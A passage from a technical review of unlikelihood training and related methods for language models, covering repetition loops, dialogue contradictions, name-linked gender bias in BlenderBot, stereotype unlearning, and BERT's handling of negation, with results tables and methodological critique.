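At the highest weight, the model used frequent words about as often as people do. It mostly replaced them with words of medium frequency, which it now overused, and it still used the rarest words too little. This resembles the hobby example, in which penalising "shopping" mainly made "fashion" more likely. Perplexity also rose substantially at this weight, although people preferred talking to the penalised chatbot at both weights the team tested with them.

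The size of each penalty depended on the word's overall frequency and not on the context, so the method could leave differences between names in place.

### Contradictions

A chatbot that has said it dislikes running should not then say it loves running. Li and colleagues trained a model to avoid such contradictions with Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from conversations. Crowdworkers had labelled the facts in each sentence, and these labels determined whether two sentences agreed, contradicted each other or were unrelated. The team used likelihood training on the compatible pairs and penalised every word of the second sentence in about 110,000 contradictory pairs.

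They then measured the perplexity of replies, where lower perplexity means a more probable reply. Before this training, contradictory replies had an average perplexity of 12.5 and unrelated ones 36.7. Given one of each, the model rated the unrelated reply more probable only 18% of the time. Afterwards, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9 and the model rated the unrelated reply more probable 78% of the time. Perplexity on ordinary conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The gain was smaller when the input was a whole conversation, where the model rated the unrelated reply more probable 36.8% of the time before training and 69.8% after.

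The comparison did not control for training data. The penalised model was also trained on the compatible pairs in Dialogue NLI, which the baseline was not, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples. The test also scored replies that the researchers supplied, and a model that ranks these correctly may still contradict itself when it generates its own.

Li and colleagues suspected that the original model favoured contradictions because they share many words with the context, as "I love running" does with "I do not like running". If they were right, the model was relying on a spurious correlation, since shared words are a poor guide to whether two statements are compatible. In one of their examples, the original model preferred "I love running" to "I despise running" whether or not the context contained "not", while the penalised model correctly switched its preference. They did not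 run a proper test of this explanation, which would vary the number of shared words across many examples while keeping the meaning fixed.

### Rival training methods

Unlikelihood training requires specifying which words to penalise. To address this, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin combined the sequence-level penalty with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the whole text, in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021). They scored each continuation by its share of unrepeated four-token sequences and made continuations with above-average scores more probable.

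On a small GPT-2 model with greedy decoding, Lagutin and colleagues' method reduced repetition to between 0.5% and 0.9%, compared with 5.6% for unlikelihood training alone, at a similar perplexity. With nucleus sampling, however, both methods gave repetition rates of 0.6% or 0.7%. Lagutin and colleagues suggested that a classifier's rating of bias could serve as the score, but they tested the method only on repetition.

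Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, instead objected that the unlikelihood loss lowers a repeated token's probability without comparing it with the correct token. Their contrastive loss for each step is

log(1 + [sum over candidates c of exp(z_c − z_next)])

where z_c is the logit of a candidate and z_next is the logit of the true next token. The loss falls when the correct token's logit rises relative to those of the candidates, which are the previous 60 tokens. It has no direct effect on the logits of other tokens, whereas the unlikelihood loss raises them.

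In tests on a small GPT-2 model, greedy decoding gave a repetition rate of 14.4% after token- and sequence-level unlikelihood training and 0.8% after contrastive training, compared with 1.1% in human text. Perplexity on long passages was almost the same for the two methods, but on passages of 50 tokens it was 64.0 with contrastive training and 27.4 with unlikelihood training.

This comparison probably understates what unlikelihood training can do, since Welleck and colleagues and Lagutin and colleagues both reported rates of around 5% with it on GPT-2. Jiang and colleagues had to make smaller training updates with the sequence-level penalty, because larger ones reduced repetition further but produced ungrammatical text, such as the same token several times in a row. When they excluded highly repetitive texts and asked people to compare the two methods, 48% preferred the contrastive model's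 text and 43% the unlikelihood model's, not a significant difference.

More recent results for the token-level penalty are inconsistent. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the width of several Llama models so that they would take less computation to run. Removing width also makes models more repetitive. They fine-tuned the smaller models to imitate the originals, with or without methods against repetition, and counted the outputs in which a repeated phrase made up over 30% of the text.

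| Model | Imitation only | With token-level unlikelihood | With RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.30% | 5.37% | 2.23% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.13% | 1.50% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.97% | 3.10% | 0.63% |

Unlikelihood training helped one model and made the other two slightly worse. RePAIR, the method Lee and colleagues developed, helped all three. It finds the point where the smaller model begins to repeat itself, has the original model write a different continuation from there, and trains the smaller model to prefer that continuation. Unlike a penalty alone, this teaches the smaller model what to write instead. Lee and colleagues did not test sequence-level unlikelihood, which had worked much better than the token-level version in 2019.

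### Repetition in current models

Repetition is now uncommon in the leading commercial systems, but it still occurs. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro repeating itself in the coding tool Cursor. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave models almost no instructions and found repetitive text in 6.8% of outputs. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

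Repetition has returned in a more serious form in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports loops in open and closed models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to open models and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With little or no randomness in choosing tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. More randomness largely removed the loops, but the smaller models still took longer than necessary to reach an answer.

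Random sampling does not always break a repetition loop, because common sampling methods discard improbable tokens. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. Each repetition makes the next one more likely. Once the token that continues the loop reaches a probability of 0.9, the sampler discards every other token. If this happens at every position in the loop, the model cannot leave it.

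Developers often respond with penalties that lower the scores of repeated tokens during generation, without changing the model. These penalties also affect necessary repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a test in which a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". Chen and Wang found that a popular penalty called DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. They replaced the part of DRY responsible for the drop with a penalty based on how many times a passage had already recurred. This preserved accuracy, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs, such as lists and data records, ran to the length limit.

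Developers can also retrain the model. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) recommends direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Like RePAIR, this method gives the model examples of good text as well as bad.

### Is repetition learned from the data?

Welleck and colleagues blamed repetition mainly on the likelihood objective, which never trains a model to continue its own output. Their evidence was that repetition fell sharply when they changed the objective. But a remedy can reduce repetition without removing its cause. Nucleus sampling, for example, does so without changing how the model is trained.

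Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attributed repetition to the training text instead. They split each of five datasets into six parts by how repetitive the passages were and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition. The parts may have differed in other ways, so they also tested the explanation directly. They kept the likelihood objective but randomly hid repeated phrases from the model during training, so that it could rely on them less. On Wikitext-103, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 32.6% to 2.1%. Hiding the same number of random words reduced it only to 22.7%, about the same as token-level unlikelihood training (22.9%).

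This shows that likelihood training need not produce severe repetition. However, hiding repeats raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3, so the model lost useful information. Li, Lan and colleagues also argued that earlier remedies worked because they penalised repeated words, but their evidence for this is weaker. They tested it with ScaleGrad, which changes the training gradients to favour words not yet in the context. Applying ScaleGrad only to repeated words lowered the repetition rate to 6.9%, but applying it to an equally large random selection of words still lowered the rate to 10.9%.

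The data and the training objective are compatible explanations, although the two teams present them as competing. In the imagined corpus about Sarah, the link to sandwiches comes from the text, and the model learns it because this lowers the likelihood loss. Repetition could arise in the same way and then grow when decoding always selects the most probable token. *DharmaOCR* (2026) likewise attributes repetition to a combination of the training objective, patterns in the data and the decoding method.

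According to work on reasoning models, models also repeat themselves because they learn their training data imperfectly. Pipis and colleagues found that a small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose outputs it had learned from looped in only 4%. Repetition in the training text alone can't easily explain this difference.

Pipis and colleagues propose that models fall back on easy steps when they cannot identify the right one. Suppose a teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and starts again 30% of the time. A student that cannot tell which of five steps is correct will give each a probability of 14%. Starting again, at 30%, is then its most probable choice, and with greedy decoding it may do so indefinitely. A small Transformer trained on an artificial puzzle with these probabilities got stuck in such loops. They also found that if just one in 1,000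 training examples was an endless loop, the model became increasingly likely to continue a loop once it had begun.

If repetition is partly learned, the correlation behind it, between the words in the context and the words that follow, is often meaningful rather than spurious. An article about generals, for example, will keep mentioning generals. In Wikitext-103, 49% of words had already appeared in the previous 128 words, and the likelihood-trained model of Welleck and colleagues predicted such words 62% of the time. When Li, Lan and colleagues hid the earlier uses of topic words from an ordinary GPT-2 model, it gave their later uses a noticeably lower probability, but hiding earlier uses of grammatical words made no difference.

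A word's earlier use is a relevant part of the context, unlike a speaker's first name, so a good model should keep using earlier words as evidence, though it should rely on them less. The hiding test measures this reliance directly, but Li, Lan and colleagues did not compare models before and after unlikelihood training. It remains unclear whether the penalty weakens the link between earlier and later words or only makes repeated output rarer.

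## First names and gendered talk in a chatbot

Smith and Williams, unlike Li and colleagues, made the penalty on an overused word depend on the name one speaker gave. Their experiment is the most direct test of unlikelihood training against a spurious correlation, because they measured how the chatbot's words differed between women's and men's names and compared the penalised models with a control model.

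### Two copies of BlenderBot

Smith and Williams set out to correct the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook released in 2020. Its developers had trained it on Reddit discussions and then fine-tuned it on conversations meant to teach it empathy, knowledge and a consistent personality.

Two copies of the chatbot talked to each other for 12 turns. Speaker A always opened with "Hi! My name is [NAME]." The name was a random pick from 383 names that are each more common for one gender in the United States. Each speaker also received a few random lines of background, such as "i wear glasses", to vary the conversations. Since everything else was random, a consistent difference between conversations with women's and men's names must come from the names.

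In roughly a million conversations, BlenderBot overused "mom", "mall", "fashion", "waitress" and "romance" after women's names, and "salesman", "finance", "poker", "warehouse" and "engineering" after men's. The more women work in an occupation in the US, the larger the share of its mentions that tended to come in conversations with women's names (a correlation of 0.58). A few of the links look arbitrary, such as BlenderBot's more frequent use of "broccoli" and "snow" with women's names and "planet" with men's.

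A difference between groups of names can come from a single name. Smith and Williams also looked at race and ethnicity, and found that 96% of the uses of "real name" in first replies followed names associated with Black people. But over 90% of all the uses were replies to "Prince", which BlenderBot treated as the musician's name. The phrase "that name" occurred mostly with names associated with white people, mainly because of an odd reply to "Martha" in which BlenderBot asked, in capitals, why the speaker had said it.

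### Measuring the difference

Smith and Williams used two main measures. One of them, classifier bias, relies on an existing program that guesses gender from a line of conversation. The program guesses Speaker A's gender both from A's own lines and from Speaker B's replies, and a guess is correct if it matches the usual gender of A's name. Classifier bias is the program's accuracy, averaged over both genders and all lines after the introduction, minus the 50% expected from random guessing.

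The original BlenderBot had a classifier bias of 1.40 percentage points, meaning that the classifier guessed correctly 51.4% of the time. The bias was 0.15 points for names whose bearers are less than 75% one gender and 1.53 points for names that belong almost exclusively to one gender, as expected if the measure picks up a link to gender. It was also higher in the full model than in a version with 90 million parameters (0.57 points), and higher near the start of a conversation than at the end.

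A bias of 1.40 points means 14 extra correct guesses in 1,000 lines, which nobody would notice in one conversation. Smith and Williams argue that it still matters for a chatbot that talks to many people. They could measure it because they generated about 920,000 conversations for each model. Even if each conversation counted as one guess, the standard error would be about 0.05 points. But the program can detect only differences it has learned to recognise, so it might well miss a link between women and broccoli.

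The other measure compares word use directly. For each model, Smith and Williams sorted all tokens by how much more often they occurred with women's names than with men's. They divided the sorted list into six bins, each covering about a sixth of all the text, and calculated how much the use of each bin's tokens differed between the two groups of conversations. To get a single number, they squared the six differences, added them and took the square root.

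In the original model, the bin most typical of women's names had a difference of 5.90%, and the bin most typical of men's names had a difference of 7.61%. These two bins account for nearly all of the total, since the square root of 0.059² + 0.076² is 0.096 and the reported figure is 0.098. Tokens are sorted again for every model, so the measure also counts new differences. If a penalty made the chatbot say "fashion" to women instead of "shopping", "fashion" would move into an outer bin. The re-sorting also means that even an unbiased model would have a figure slightly above zero, because some tokens always differ by chance.

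### Penalising words by the gender of the name

An earlier paper, *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019), also changed the training loss, pushing a model to give equal probabilities to paired words such as "he" and "she". Smith and Williams wanted to reduce differences that do not come in pairs. The stereotype that women talk more about shopping has no obvious male counterpart, and women's names such as "Danielle" have no natural partners among men's names.

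They instead calculated a ratio for each token, dividing its frequency in conversations with one gender's names by its frequency in all conversations. If "shopping" has a frequency of 0.2 with women's names and 0.1 with men's, and the two groups are equally large, its overall frequency is 0.15 and its ratio for women's names is 1.33. Tokens that the chatbot overused with one gender's names became negative candidates in those conversations, each with a penalty proportional to its overuse. Using the same weight for every token would undercorrect the strongest links and reverse the weakest, and scaling the penalty reduces this problem.

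The token-level version applied the penalty while the model read conversations that BlenderBot had already produced. For the sequence-level version, the program picked a random point in each batch of conversations, had the model write a continuation from there, and penalised every token in the continuation that was overused for the gender of the name. Smith and Williams tuned the strength of the penalty and the size of the training updates for both versions.

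The penalty applies to overused words regardless of why they are overused. "Danielle" is first on the list of words that BlenderBot overused with women's names, and "Josh" is first on the list for men's names. Penalising all overused tokens would discourage the chatbot from repeating a name it has just been given, even though most people would consider such repetition polite. If a word was overused with only one name, as "real name" was with Prince, the penalty would still apply to that word after every name of that gender.

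### Name scrambling and controlled generation

Name scrambling changes the training text but keeps the ordinary likelihood loss. Smith and Williams took BlenderBot's own conversations, replaced Speaker A's name with another chosen at random from the list, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This is a form of counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps names or other group terms in the training data.

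With the frequencies above, scrambling would give "shopping" a frequency of 0.15 after both women's and men's names. A model could then no longer lower its loss by using the name to predict the word. Unlikelihood training, by contrast, uses conversations that still contain the correlation between name and word. Scrambling also needs no list of gendered words and leaves their total frequency unchanged.

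Controlled generation attaches labels to the training text. In one version, Smith and Williams labelled each line with the gender the classifier detected, or "neutral" if the classifier's confidence was below about 55%. In the other, they averaged the overuse ratios of a line's tokens and labelled the line "bias" if the average exceeded 1.008, and "no_bias" otherwise. They always gave the trained chatbot the label "neutral" or "no_bias" when it generated text.

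The control model had further training on BlenderBot's conversations without a penalty, labels or changed names.

| Model | Classifier bias, percentage points | Difference in token distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 1.40 | 0.098 |
| Control model | 1.10 | 0.103 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 1.10 | 0.108 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 0.34 | 0.074 |
| Name scrambling | 0.15 | 0.035 |
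| Controlled generation, classifier labels | 0.89 | 0.215 |
| Controlled generation, overuse labels | 0.12 | 0.150 |

The control model is a fairer baseline than the original because, like all the corrected models, it used greedy decoding with no minimum length. The original used beam search, with a minimum of 20 tokens per reply and a block on repeating phrases from the conversation. The fall from 1.40 to 1.10 therefore reflects both further training and different decoding. Token-level unlikelihood removed none of the classifier bias relative to the control model, although a comparison with the original would suggest that it removed a fifth.

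Sequence-level unlikelihood training weakened the link between names and words. Compared with the control model, it reduced classifier bias by 69% and the difference in token distributions by 28%. Name scrambling reduced them more, by 86% and 66%.

Oddly, the penalty reduced classifier bias more than it reduced differences between tokens, even though it acted on tokens. This may be because other words replaced the penalised ones. Smith and Williams took the overuse ratios from the original conversations, so a word that became more common as a replacement would escape the penalty but still count in the measure of token differences. A list of the words that each corrected model overused would help to settle this, but they did not publish one.

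One measure is not enough to compare the methods. Controlled generation with the labels based on overuse had the lowest classifier bias, but its token distributions differed more than the control model's. Its classifier bias was low partly because it is an average of 0.50 for Speaker A's lines and −0.20 for Speaker B's, where a negative figure means that the classifier guessed wrong more often than right. Name scrambling scored 0.17 and 0.13, and sequence-level unlikelihood scored 0.44 and 0.26. Smith and Williams suggest that controlled generation is roundabout because the model must first learn what the labels refer to.

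The table has one figure per method, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The gap between 1.10 and 0.34 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 0.15 and 0.12 may not be.

### New introductions and fixed sentences

Smith and Williams trained and tested the penalised models on the same list of names, so the results above do not establish whether the penalty would help someone whose name was not on the list. They also tested a different kind of introduction, "Hi! I am a/an [ADJECTIVE] [NOUN].", with adjectives such as "elderly" or "enthusiastic" and nouns such as "woman" or "man". In addition, they used the gender portions of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a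 higher probability, minus 50.

| Model | Classifier bias after gendered introductions | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 2.92 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| Control model | 2.47 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 1.99 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 1.26 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| Name scrambling | 2.32 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Controlled generation, overuse labels | 1.75 | 6.7 | 4.6 |

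With gendered introductions, sequence-level unlikelihood reduced bias the most, to about half the control model's level. Name scrambling barely improved on the control. The difference fits how the methods work. Scrambling breaks the link between names and topics, but not the link between the word "woman" and those topics. The unlikelihood penalty acts on the topic words themselves, so it can also make them less common when something other than a name reveals gender.

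This makes the result good evidence that the penalised model had done more than memorise exceptions for a list of names. It is weaker evidence about spurious correlations, because a stated gender is relevant to a conversation in a way that one guessed from a name is not. If a speaker introduces herself as an elderly woman and later mentions being a woman, she is only being consistent, but the line would still add to the classifier bias.

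On the sentence pairs, by contrast, sequence-level unlikelihood scored worse than the control model. Smith and Williams used 497 pairs from StereoSet and 262 from CrowS-Pairs, so the gaps of 1.4 and 1.1 points correspond to seven and three pairs. That is too few to conclude that the penalty strengthened stereotypes, although there is no sign that it weakened them. The better scores of token-level unlikelihood come from differences of ten and six pairs.

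If the pattern is real, it resembles the result for repetition in GPT-2, where sequence-level training changed the text the model generated but not its predictions on human text. The sentence pairs are also human text, so the penalty may change what a chatbot tends to say without changing how it scores sentences it did not generate.

The sentence pairs are also flawed. In *WarBias*, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) summarise earlier criticism that many of the supposedly opposite sentences in both collections simply negate the stereotype, state a fact or are irrelevant, instead of countering the stereotype. Smith and Williams knew of these problems and treated the scores only as a rough guide.

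### Less human, slightly more offensive

To check quality, Smith and Williams showed crowdworkers a conversation by a corrected model next to one by the original, and asked which speaker sounded more human and which they would rather talk to for a long time. They collected at least 400 comparisons for each result. With sequence-level unlikelihood, the corrected model's Speaker A sounded more human in 44% of comparisons, significantly below half, and its Speaker B in 47%. The crowdworkers had no clear preference about whom to talk to. Smith and Williams suggest that suppressing gendered words may make conversations seem artificial.

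The crowdworkers did not rate the control model, so the greedy decoding or the further training could also be responsible. Name scrambling used the same decoding and training conversations, and its speakers sounded more human than the original in 48% and 51% of comparisons. This is some evidence that the penalty itself makes speakers sound less human, but the gap between 44% and 48% is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.5 points. Controlled generation with overuse labels did better, at 53% and 55%.

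An automatic classifier judged 0.35% of the utterances from the model trained with sequence-level unlikelihood offensive, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. The rate was 0.23% for the original model and 0.19% for the control. Smith and Williams emphasise that the rates are low for all the models, but they do not explain the increase.

Smith and Williams also measured how word use varied with both gender and race, but they did not include unlikelihood training in this test. The difference in token distributions across eight groups of names was 0.145 in the original model, 0.254 in the control model and 0.043 after name scrambling. The increase in the control model means that further training on a chatbot's own conversations can strengthen a correlation. It is unknown whether the unlikelihood penalty would have prevented this increase.

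### Which reactions to a name are legitimate?

Smith and Williams themselves raise the main objection to a chatbot that assumes nothing from a name, which is that some people may feel it erases or undervalues their identity. Their answer is provisional, since they accept that other settings could be valid once chatbots are easier to control. Ideally, users could choose whether a chatbot makes assumptions about them, and more people would have a say in which reactions are acceptable.

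The objection applies to some of the overused words more than others. Talking about malls to someone called Danielle assumes something about her interests, but the model may say "mom" because she has already mentioned her children. Name scrambling handles this better than the penalty because it removes the influence of the name and still lets the model respond to anything else the person says. The penalty discourages "mom" in every conversation that began with a woman's name, even where it is the natural word.

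Based on these results, they recommend name scrambling for systems in which a name should make no difference, such as an assistant that schedules meetings, and unlikelihood training for reducing gender bias in a way that extends beyond names.

OpenAI uses a similar set-up to test GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in 2026, but counts only harmful differences in stereotypes. A user says "Hi, I'm [NAME].", the model greets the user by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." OpenAI compares replies to names more common among men, such as Brian, with those to names more common among women, such as Ashley. An older model, GPT-4o, rates the differences, and OpenAI found its ratings to be consistent with people's. Because the test's more than 600 prompts were chosen to be about ten times as likely as ordinary requests to reveal bias, OpenAI divides the result by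 ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

A chatbot that mentioned broccoli more often to women would pass this standard. The standard suits a product whose users may welcome some personal touches, but it suits an experiment on spurious correlations less well, because a harmless link between a name and a vegetable would be just as good a test of whether training can remove what a model has learned by accident.

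### Later work on unlearning stereotypes

Nobody appears to have repeated the unlikelihood experiment on a newer chatbot, although the problem persists. In fill-in-the-blank tests by Bhetwal and colleagues, gender affected six current models' choice of names more than age, popularity or race did, though the effects varied greatly with the sentence. Researchers who penalise models for stereotypes now mostly describe their work as unlearning, or making a trained model forget chosen material, and they use losses other than unlikelihood.

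Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, developed a method called BiasUnlearn. Its stated goal is close to the definition of a removed spurious correlation, since a neutral word should be equally probable in contexts that differ only in the group they mention. The training program lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences from StereoSet with a loss called negative preference optimisation:

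loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the probability of the text under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-probability of the text is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start of training, r is 1 and the slope is 1, the same as for negative likelihood. With β = 1, the slope falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before. The loss therefore has less effect as the text becomes less probable, as the unlikelihood loss does, but it initially acts as strongly on rare stereotypes as on common ones.

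BiasUnlearn combines this penalty with likelihood training on anti-stereotyped sentences and a loss that discourages drift from the original model on unrelated text. To avoid reversing the bias, it adds some anti-stereotyped sentences to the penalised set and swaps the penalised and rewarded sets whenever the model starts to prefer the anti-stereotypes.

Liu and colleagues compared BiasUnlearn with counterfactual data augmentation, in which they trained the models on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences. This is a rough control, because it uses similar examples without a penalty. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotyped sentence, where 50% means no preference. The StereoSet figures cover gender, profession, race and religion, and the CrowS-Pairs figures cover only gender.

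| Model | StereoSet: original | Augmentation | BiasUnlearn | CrowS-Pairs: original | Augmentation | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3% | 52.6% | 50.6% | 59.2% | 59.9% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2% | 47.6% | 49.9% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.7% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 60.3% | 40.1% | 49.6% |

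On StereoSet, which supplied the training sentences, augmentation alone produced most of the improvement. On CrowS-Pairs, it barely changed the two GPT-2 models and reversed Llama-3-8B's preference, while BiasUnlearn brought all four models close to 50%. Smith and Williams similarly found that changing the data worked well for names but carried over poorly to gendered introductions, while the penalty carried over better.

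The penalty depended heavily on the other parts of the method. On GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues measured how often the model preferred a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. The full method scored 93.0% after 1,000 updates. Without likelihood training on anti-stereotyped sentences, the score fell to 57.7%, not far above chance. Removing either the loss for drifting or the mixed-in anti-stereotypes left the score above 86%, but the models came to prefer anti-stereotypes, choosing the stereotyped sentence only 43.1% and 44.7% of the time, respectively.

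Unlearning can also change a model's stereotypes when developers are trying to remove something else. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied a method that makes a model forget text by shifting its internal representation of that text in a chosen direction. They report that the choice of direction can control the model's stereotypical bias as a side effect. It is therefore worth testing for new correlations after any unlearning.

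Makovska and colleagues independently tested BiasUnlearn on stereotypes about military veterans and people displaced within their own country. Their WarBias dataset contains 1,007 sets of sentences in Ukrainian and English, based on 120 claims, such as the claim that displaced people damage rented housing. Each set has a sentence that expresses a stereotype, one that counters the stereotype, and one about the same group on an unrelated topic.

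Their score isolates the effect of the group better than StereoSet's. For each sentence, they replaced the group's name with a neutral word, such as "people" for "veterans", and subtracted the log-probability of the neutral version from that of the original. They counted how often this difference was larger for the stereotyped sentence than for the one countering the stereotype. Without the subtraction, the results would depend partly on length, because the countering sentence was longer in 84% of the sets.

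Six models were fine-tuned with BiasUnlearn and with weighted gradient ascent, a relative of negative likelihood, separately for each group and language, which gave 48 trained versions. On claims that did not appear in the training data, even in paraphrase, the preference for stereotypes fell in 46 of the 48. The drop was statistically significant in 20 of the 24 versions trained with BiasUnlearn and in 15 of the 24 trained with gradient ascent. So penalizing some stereotypes about a group can weaken a model's preference for other stereotypes about the same group, an effect the 2021 experiment did not examine.

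But many versions overcorrected. Most of those trained in Ukrainian chose the stereotyped sentence only 20% to 35% of the time, so they now favoured the opposite. Makovska and colleagues do not count this as a success. Some models had no clear preference to begin with, so a penalty could only create an imbalance. The size of the fall in the score is therefore a poor measure of improvement. A developer needs to know how far the score is from 50%, and on which side.

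The models' answers to questions changed much less than their scores for sentences. Makovska and colleagues described two people, one of whom belonged to the group, and asked which of them had done something such as damage furniture, without giving enough information to tell. They did not offer "unknown" as an answer. Where BiasUnlearn significantly reduced the preference for stereotyped sentences, the reduction ranged from 7.2 to 50.9 percentage points. The share of answers that matched the stereotype changed by at most 5.6 points across the 48 versions, and sometimes it rose.

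## Answers that ignore the word "not"

BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, rated "fly" as the most likely ending for "Birds cannot ___". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" or a similar word into thousands of fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts. In the largest group of sentences, BERT's top prediction was the same with and without the negation 52% of the time. *What BERT is not* (2019) reports that in simple sentences about categories, such as "A robin is a ___", BERT always rated the correct category as more likely than a wrong one. It still always did so when the sentence was changed to "A robin is not a ___", where the correct category makes the sentence false.

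### A useful link in the wrong sentence

Kassner and Schütze concluded that models mostly choose answers that often occur with the subject and ignore the negation. The link between birds and flying is real, and a good model should use it to complete "Birds can ___". It is spurious only in the sense that it holds in most sentences about birds but not in one with "cannot". The assumption that "the president" means the current president is similarly useful until the context overrides it.

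In another sense, completing "Birds cannot" with "fly" is the opposite of linking names to topics, because the model ignores a relevant word instead of responding to an irrelevant one. Detecting this fault takes a sensitivity test, which checks that the output changes when "not" is added, instead of an invariance test. A remedy also has to leave the model's completion of "Birds can" unchanged.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models use the word "not", but often too weakly to overcome the link between a subject and its usual answer. Zhou and colleagues gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong answer. The models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Adding "not" still shifted the scores toward the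 right answer in at least 95% of cases. Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, then raised the usual answer's score again in the later layers. Disabling the later attention layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, although Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer using the same prompts, which inflates the result.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in training text, so they trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of plain and negated sentences. It memorised about 90% of them, but completed only about 20% of new sentences correctly. When they fine-tuned the model to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. More negated text may therefore help less than an explicit signal that a statement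 is false, which an unlikelihood penalty can provide.

### Penalising the old answer in BERT

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues applied the penalty to Wikipedia sentences in *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021). A program analysed each sentence's grammar and used hand-written rules to negate the sentence, so that "Humans have a rational soul" became "Humans do not have a rational soul". A native speaker judged 94 of 100 such negations correct. The program then hid one word in each negated sentence, usually the object of the verb, and the unlikelihood loss lowered the probability BERT gave that word.

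Adding "not" to a sentence does not always make it false. "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River" may well be true of somebody, so penalising "improvements" there would be arbitrary. Hosseini and colleagues therefore put the original sentence before the negated one as a reference. After the sentence "Humans have a rational soul", for example, "soul" is the wrong ending for the negated version.

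To preserve the model's ordinary knowledge, they also trained it on pairs in which the second sentence was an unchanged copy of the first, and on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. A second loss penalised any departure from the original BERT's probabilities on these examples. They trained a control model with only this second loss.

The table shows how often each model completed a negated sentence with the answer to the same sentence without the negation. The sentences come from four sources, and the averages give each source equal weight.

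| Model | SQuAD | ConceptNet | T-REx | Google-RE | Average error, negated | Average accuracy, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 8.6% | 2.2% | 21.4% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| Control model | 5.0% | 1.2% | 21.8% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Penalty with reference sentence | 2.1% | 0.7% | 11.9% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Penalty without reference sentence | 6.0% | 1.3% | 21.5% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 17.3% |

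The penalty with the reference sentence halved the error rate relative to the control without changing accuracy on plain sentences. The test sentences had no reference in front of them, so the effect carried over to a format the penalty had not covered.

Without the original sentence as a reference, the penalty had no more effect than the control, possibly because BERT usually assigns the hidden word a low probability in an isolated sentence, so the penalty has little to reduce. When the original sentence is included, BERT can copy the word from it, which makes the word probable.

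The method also failed on a larger version of BERT, where the average error was 9.2% before training and 9.5% after. Updates ten times as large lowered the error to 7.7%, but accuracy on plain sentences fell from 19.4% to 15.7%. Hosseini and colleagues thought this model needed more tuning.

The error rates are low partly because BERT answered few of the plain sentences correctly. The test counts an error only if the model gives the correct answer to the plain sentence, so a model that wrongly answers "Rome" to both versions passes. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, point out that a model could reach an error rate of zero by answering negated sentences at random. They also obtained low error rates without penalising any answer, by training BERT to tell whether the second of two sentences was the real continuation of the first or a copy of that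 continuation with "not" added or removed. This reduced the error rate on T-REx from 22.3% to 2.4%.

Some of the penalised model's answers look sensible. It completed "iOS is not developed by ___" with "Microsoft" instead of "Apple". It completed "Charles Nodier did not die in ___" with "vain" instead of "Paris", which is fluent and avoids the wrong city, but the sentence is no longer about where he died.

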